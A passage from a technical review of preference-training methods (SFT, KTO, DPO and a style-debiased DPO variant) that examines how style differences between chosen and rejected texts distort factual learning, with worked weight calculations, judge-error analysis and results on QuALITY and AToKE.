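The theory covers methods that compare two texts. SFT never sees the rejected texts, and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) learns from single texts marked good or bad, so a developer might try either one to avoid the problem. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, KTO and DPO in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a spurious pattern.

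Their tests on answering questions about a document are the closest to factual fidelity. Correct answers contained an irrelevant keyword in one data set and a date in another. In a third, the correct answer always came from the last 70% of the passage. In the fourth, the chosen answer in every spurious example was "no answer". The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models, with 10% and 90% spurious examples.

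| Spurious pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Position in the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| "No answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

SFT was more accurate in most of these tests. Shuieh and colleagues suggest that preference methods may overemphasize superficial patterns, but the table doesn't support that explanation. DPO's accuracy was already about 30% when only a tenth of the data had the pattern, and it hardly changed when nearly all of the data did. The spurious data affected SFT most, especially when the chosen answers taught it to decline.

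On mathematics problems the order was reversed, and DPO did better than SFT. With an irrelevant word in the correct solutions, DPO scored 77.5% and SFT scored 55.1%. More spurious data again made little difference, with scores of 78.1% and 56.7%, so the gap between the methods probably reflects how well each suits the task.

DPO may look stable partly because it changed the models less. Shuieh and colleagues trained with SFT for three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, but with DPO for only one pass at 0.000003. They report no scores for the untrained models, which would show how much each method changed them.

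The keyword and date results don't contradict the theory either. An unnecessary date doesn't make an answer wrong, so a model could learn to add dates without losing accuracy. To test whether the trained model relies on dates, researchers could have it choose between a correct answer without a date and a wrong answer with one.

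## Reversing pairs that differ only in style

Developers can also find ties among their existing preference pairs. In style-debiased DPO, which Yamamoto and Kawahara proposed in September 2026, a language model identifies pairs whose rejected text is as accurate as the chosen text. Training then reverses these pairs, making the rejected text the preferred one. The reversed pairs are meant to cancel the style signal from the rest of the data.

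### Rejected answers that are correct

Yamamoto and Kawahara want a model to answer questions about a small set of documents from memory. They first train it further on a large amount of synthetic plain text about the documents, a step called continued pretraining. GPT-5 mini then writes questions and reference answers, and the model answers the same questions. The reference answer becomes the chosen text, and the model's own answer becomes the rejected text.

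These negatives are sampled from the model, not edited from a good text. The lesson still applies to edited negatives, because both procedures assign the label without comparing the two texts.

In one published pair, the question is how the character Charlie reacts to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. Both texts give brief reasoning for option C, that the building's grandeur seems hollow without people. The chosen text has 76 words and the rejected one has 116. Standard DPO would lower the probability of the rejected text because of its wording, even though its answer is correct.

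How often a pair differs only in style depends on what the model already knows. An earlier method, *PASTA* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026), used news articles published after the model's training, and the model initially answered only 2% of the questions correctly. Most rejected answers were wrong, and the first round of standard DPO raised accuracy from 38% to 67% on 100 questions from the training set. In the newer experiments, continued pretraining had already taught the model many of the facts, and about two thirds of the rejected answers on one of the two tests were correct.

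A correct rejected text is not always harmful. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes DPO on mathematics pairs in which one model wrote both texts. The trained model scored 57.3% when the rejected solutions were wrong and 56.7% when they were right. Because the texts shared a writer, they probably had few consistent differences in style for the trained model to learn. The harm seems to occur only when the rejected text is correct and its style distinguishes it from the chosen text.

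### The cancelling weight

The method first scores each rejected answer for factual agreement, from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a real error. Let $c_i$ be 1 for pairs with a real error and 0 for style-only pairs, and let $p$ be the share of pairs with a real error. With $\Delta_i$ as the DPO gap before multiplication by $\beta$, the loss on a pair is

$$c_i\big[-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_i)\big]+(1-c_i)\,w\,\big[-\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta_i)\big],\qquad w=\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

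The minus sign in the second term reverses the pair, and the weight $w$ balances the pushes in the two directions. Before training, every pair pushes equally hard. If every pair also has the same style difference, $N$ pairs give $Np$ pushes towards the chosen style and $N(1-p)$ pushes of weight $w$ in the opposite direction. These balance when $Np=wN(1-p)$.

Yamamoto and Kawahara illustrate this with five pairs, two with a factual error and three that differ only in style. Here $p=0.4$, so $w=0.4/0.6=2/3$. Each pair contributes one unit of style, and each pair with a factual error also contributes one unit of fact. The table compares their method with alternatives at the first training step.

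| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Style | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Train as usual (standard DPO) | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Discard | 2 | 2 |
| Label at random, as in tie training | 2 on average | 2 |
| Reverse at full weight | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |
| Reverse at weight 2/3 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 |

Discarding the style-only pairs leaves the style signal in the other two kinds of pairs, because their reference answers also have their own style. F-DPO also flips labels, but only when the chosen text is false and the rejected text is true, so it leaves style-only pairs unchanged.

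The balance holds only at the start. As the model learns to rank the pairs with errors, their pushes weaken, while the reversed pairs keep pushing towards the rejected style. The least-squares approximation used for tie training shows where this leads. It gives every pair a margin of 2, so the weight on facts $\theta_c$ and the weight on the chosen style $\theta_s$ satisfy

$$\theta_c+\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta},\qquad -\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}.$$

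The solution is $\theta_c=4/\beta$ and $\theta_s=-2/\beta$. Facts count twice as much as style, but the model now gives a higher score to the style of the rejected texts. This is the correlation leakage that Moya and colleagues described, and Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that their method doesn't remove it. They rely on a low learning rate and early stopping.

### Two ways to score agreement

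GPT-5 mini scores factual agreement in one of two ways. For the pairwise score, it compares the rejected answer with the chosen one and ignores differences in length and detail. For the context-grounded score, it also uses the source document, so it can catch an error in a detail that the chosen answer leaves out.

On the same 26,291 multiple-choice pairs, about 11% of the rejected answers counted as wrong under the pairwise score and about 33% under the context-grounded score. The weight on reversed pairs is therefore about 0.12 with the pairwise score and 0.5 with the context-grounded one. Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute the difference to finer judgement, since checking against the document exposes mistakes about motives and causes.

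Some of the difference may be about wording. The context-grounded prompt asks whether the answer uses the same key terms as the source. The method then multiplies the judge's score by

$$\min\!\Big(1,\frac{v_l}{v_w}\Big),$$

where $v_l$ and $v_w$ are the shares of the rejected and chosen texts' words that lie in runs of three or more words copied from the source. The factor is meant to penalise vague answers, but it also penalises paraphrase.

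If the note about apixaban is both the source and the chosen text, $v_w=1$. Its faithful paraphrase has 27 words, and the only three-word run it shares with the note is "apixaban 5 mg". The factor is therefore $3/27\approx0.11$, which lowers even a perfect judge score to far below 0.5, so the method treats the paraphrase as a factual error. When 2.5 mg replaces 5 mg in the note, 17 of the 18 words are still in copied runs, and the factor is 0.94. It is better to leave out both the factor and the question about key terms when scoring edited expert text this way.

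### Results on QuALITY

QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 of these stories and articles, then on 52,582 preference pairs with the context-grounded score. The model answered 4,609 questions without seeing the articles. The table shows accuracy at the best checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of the model) and after training on all the preference data.

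| Training after continued pretraining | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 56.2% | – |
| Standard DPO, original setting | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| Standard DPO, a quarter of the original learning rate | 56.5% | 56.3% |
| Standard DPO, only pairs with a real error | 56.1% | 55.6% |
| SamPO | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 58.0% |

Standard DPO did no better than the baseline in any meaningful way. The best of nine combinations of learning rate and filter reached 56.8%.

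SamPO, introduced by Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, corrects only for length. DPO's implicit reward is a sum with one term per token, so a longer text contributes more terms. For each pair, SamPO randomly samples as many tokens from each text as the shorter one contains. The model still processes both texts in full, but if the chosen text has 60 tokens and the rejected one 130, each reward is a sum of 60 terms.

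Lu and colleagues found that DPO performs poorly when the chosen texts are shorter than the rejected ones. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 27,000 such pairs, and its average over five benchmarks fell from 49.7 to 40.6. Training with SamPO instead gave an average of 49.7. The rejected answer is also longer in at least 98% of the QuALITY pairs, and the same is true of pairs that set a physician's shorthand against a wordier paraphrase. Length therefore explains part of standard DPO's failure, but SamPO's best score was still about two points below that of style-debiased DPO.

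That lead is less secure than it looks. Yamamoto and Kawahara repeated their method with three random seeds. The best checkpoints scored 59.2%, 59.9% and 56.6%, all above the baseline. The final checkpoints scored 58.0%, 55.8% and 56.7%, and their average of 56.8% is below SamPO's single final score. Picking the best checkpoint by its score on the test questions also overstates the accuracy of a method whose results fluctuate during training.

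The ablation has a similar problem. Yamamoto and Kawahara compare the full method's score of 59.2% with 55.8% without the reversal, but the run without reversal used twice the learning rate. At that rate, the full method scored 56.6%, only 0.8 points higher. The fourth row of the table gives a better comparison. That run used the lower learning rate and trained only on pairs with a real error, and it scored three points below the full method. But the two runs also differ in the amount of data and in a penalty that style-debiased DPO applies when a correct rejected answer becomes less probable than under the reference model.

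After continued pretraining, the model mostly gave a bare answer, averaging 28 words. SamPO reduced this to two words, such as "Answer: B". The best checkpoint of style-debiased DPO averaged 200 words and usually recalled the story before choosing an option. The style signal evidently did not cancel, and the model moved towards the long style of the rejected texts, as the calculation above predicts. Reasoning before answering often helps language models, so some of the gain may come from this change of style rather than a cleaner factual signal. Training on the reversed pairs alone would test whether style contributes to the gain, because those pairs contain almost no factual signal.

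### Results on AToKE

The second test, AToKE, is about facts that change over time. For example, the footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976, and the model must give the right club for the period asked about. Answers are short, so Yamamoto and Kawahara used the pairwise score. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

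| Model | Rejected answers with a real error | Continued pretraining only | Standard DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13% | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 73% | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.916 |

These differences are much larger than on QuALITY and go in the same direction for all three models, although each result comes from a single seed. Qwen3-8B still got worse on questions that name a period and ask about the new fact, losing 1,001 correct answers and gaining 725. In most of the lost cases it gave the answer to a different question, so the training had overwritten some facts while making others easier to retrieve.

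Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that the share of correct rejected answers determines whether standard DPO fails. The Gemma results only partly support this. Nearly three quarters of Gemma's rejected answers were wrong, yet standard DPO still lowered its accuracy slightly, while style-debiased DPO produced its largest gain. Each of Gemma's rejected answers was longer than the chosen one, so a strong style cue may do harm even when most labels are right.

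### Do all pairs share one style difference?

The cancelling weight is based on the assumption that they do. This assumption fails for the QuALITY data, because half of the pairs are multiple-choice and half are free text. Rejected answers average 135 words in the multiple-choice pairs and 254 in the free-text pairs, while chosen answers average 61 and 73.

The style signals can still cancel if the average style difference is the same in the pairs with errors and in the style-only pairs. Yamamoto and Kawahara checked this for format and found real errors in 33.4% of multiple-choice pairs and 33.6% of free-text pairs, so the error pairs and style-only pairs contain nearly the same mix of formats. They calculate that the small difference in mix leaves less than 0.5% of the style signal from one group uncancelled.

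Length balances less well. In the multiple-choice format, rejected answers average 146 words when they contain an error and 134 when they are correct. If the chosen answers average 61 words in both groups, the rejected answers are longer by 85 words in one group and 73 in the other, so about a seventh of the length signal remains. That is a large improvement on standard DPO, but unmeasured features could be further out of balance.

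Edited expert text can meet the condition if the same model rewrites every text with the same prompt and the errors are introduced independently of the rewriting. A developer could paraphrase all the discharge letters and then change the dose in some of the paraphrases. Style would then be the same on average in letters with and without a changed dose, and the developer would know which letters were changed.

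Mixing kinds of edit breaks the condition. Suppose the two pairs with errors change only the dose, so they have no style difference, and the three style-only pairs are full paraphrases. At weight 2/3, the style total is $0-2=-2$. The model would learn to prefer machine wording to the physician's as strongly as it learns to prefer the right dose. Heavy rewriting also tends to introduce more factual errors than light rewriting, so pairs with errors may have a larger style difference even when one model does all the editing. Calculating $p$ and the weight separately for each editor and each degree of rewriting should reduce both problems.

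Evidence is mixed on whether language models edit text in similar ways. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three language models revise 86 student essays. The revisions shifted the essays in a common direction whichever model made them, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 features of style in 273,420 edited texts. Editing lowered the proportion of content words very consistently, by an average of about three times the standard deviation of the change. But the three editing models differed on other features. One made the distribution of words more even, although editing made it less even on average. It is therefore reasonable to treat the style difference as approximately the same across edits by one model, but risky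 to do so across several models.

Abdulhai and colleagues also found that edits meant to affect only style often change the meaning. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model asked to correct only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. Reversing such a pair would train a model to prefer the false version.

When a developer can keep edits small, the chosen and rejected texts have few style differences to cancel out. *EAVer* (2026) describes a fact-checking model trained on 794 pairs in which the chosen text copies the rejected one and corrects only the wrong verdicts. The correction changes "supported" to "unsupported" in 405 pairs and does the reverse in 389, so neither verdict predicts which text was chosen. *TD-DPO* (2026) reports that keeping edits minimal raised standard DPO's score by 2.7 points on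 a clinical dialogue task. However, pairs this similar bring back the risk of likelihood displacement.

### Errors by the judge

In the five-pair example, the judge's two kinds of mistake have very different effects. If it marks one correct rejected text as wrong, three pairs count as errors and two as style-only, so $w$ becomes 1.5. The style total is $3-2\times1.5=0$ and the fact total is still 2. If it misses one of the two real errors, $w$ becomes 0.25. Style still cancels, but the missed pair now counts against factual accuracy, and the fact total falls from 2 to $1-0.25=0.75$. A missed error does less harm in tie training, where a random label on that pair would leave a fact total of 1 on average. Random labels also don't depend on a shared style difference. Yamamoto and Kawahara call random labels a natural comparison but have not run it.

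Judges that see only a reference answer tend to make the less harmful mistake, rejecting correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that such a judge wrongly rejected 66 of 624 answers and wrongly accepted 5, mostly because the reference was incomplete. The questions in that study were short and factual. A missing line about aspirin is easier to overlook in a long clinical letter, and the pairwise prompt includes an instruction to ignore differences in detail.

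Judges can also disregard the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by them. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Newer judges are apparently much better at following the reference, though the test did not include GPT-5 mini. This weakness matters most where the source departs from common knowledge, as when a patient takes an unusual dose for a good reason.

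GPT-5 mini wrote the QuALITY training questions and reference answers, scored the pairs for both tests and graded the AToKE answers. No person checked its scores. Only the QuALITY test results, which show the smaller gains, are independent of it, because a program can compare the chosen letter with the answer key. For expert text, a clinician could check a sample of the pairs that the judge labels style-only, since a missed error in those pairs does the most harm.

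### Repetition after long training

Every chosen answer on QuALITY ends with the option and then an end-of-text token. Reversing two thirds of the pairs also had the unintended effect of making that ending less likely, and in early runs the model repeated the same sentence until it reached the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara fixed most of this by leaving the end-of-text token out of the loss.

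The problem returned with longer training. On QuALITY, 2.8% of answers reached the limit at the best checkpoint and 14% at the end of training. Among the final model's answers in a valid format, 44.5% of those that reached the limit were correct, compared with 60.0% of normal ones.

On AToKE, 18% of answers exceeded 1,000 words, and one repeated the same sentence 113 times. The grader still marked 98.8% of these long answers correct, because it accepts any answer that contains the right fact and does not contradict it. The score of 0.982 is therefore weak evidence that the answers are usable.
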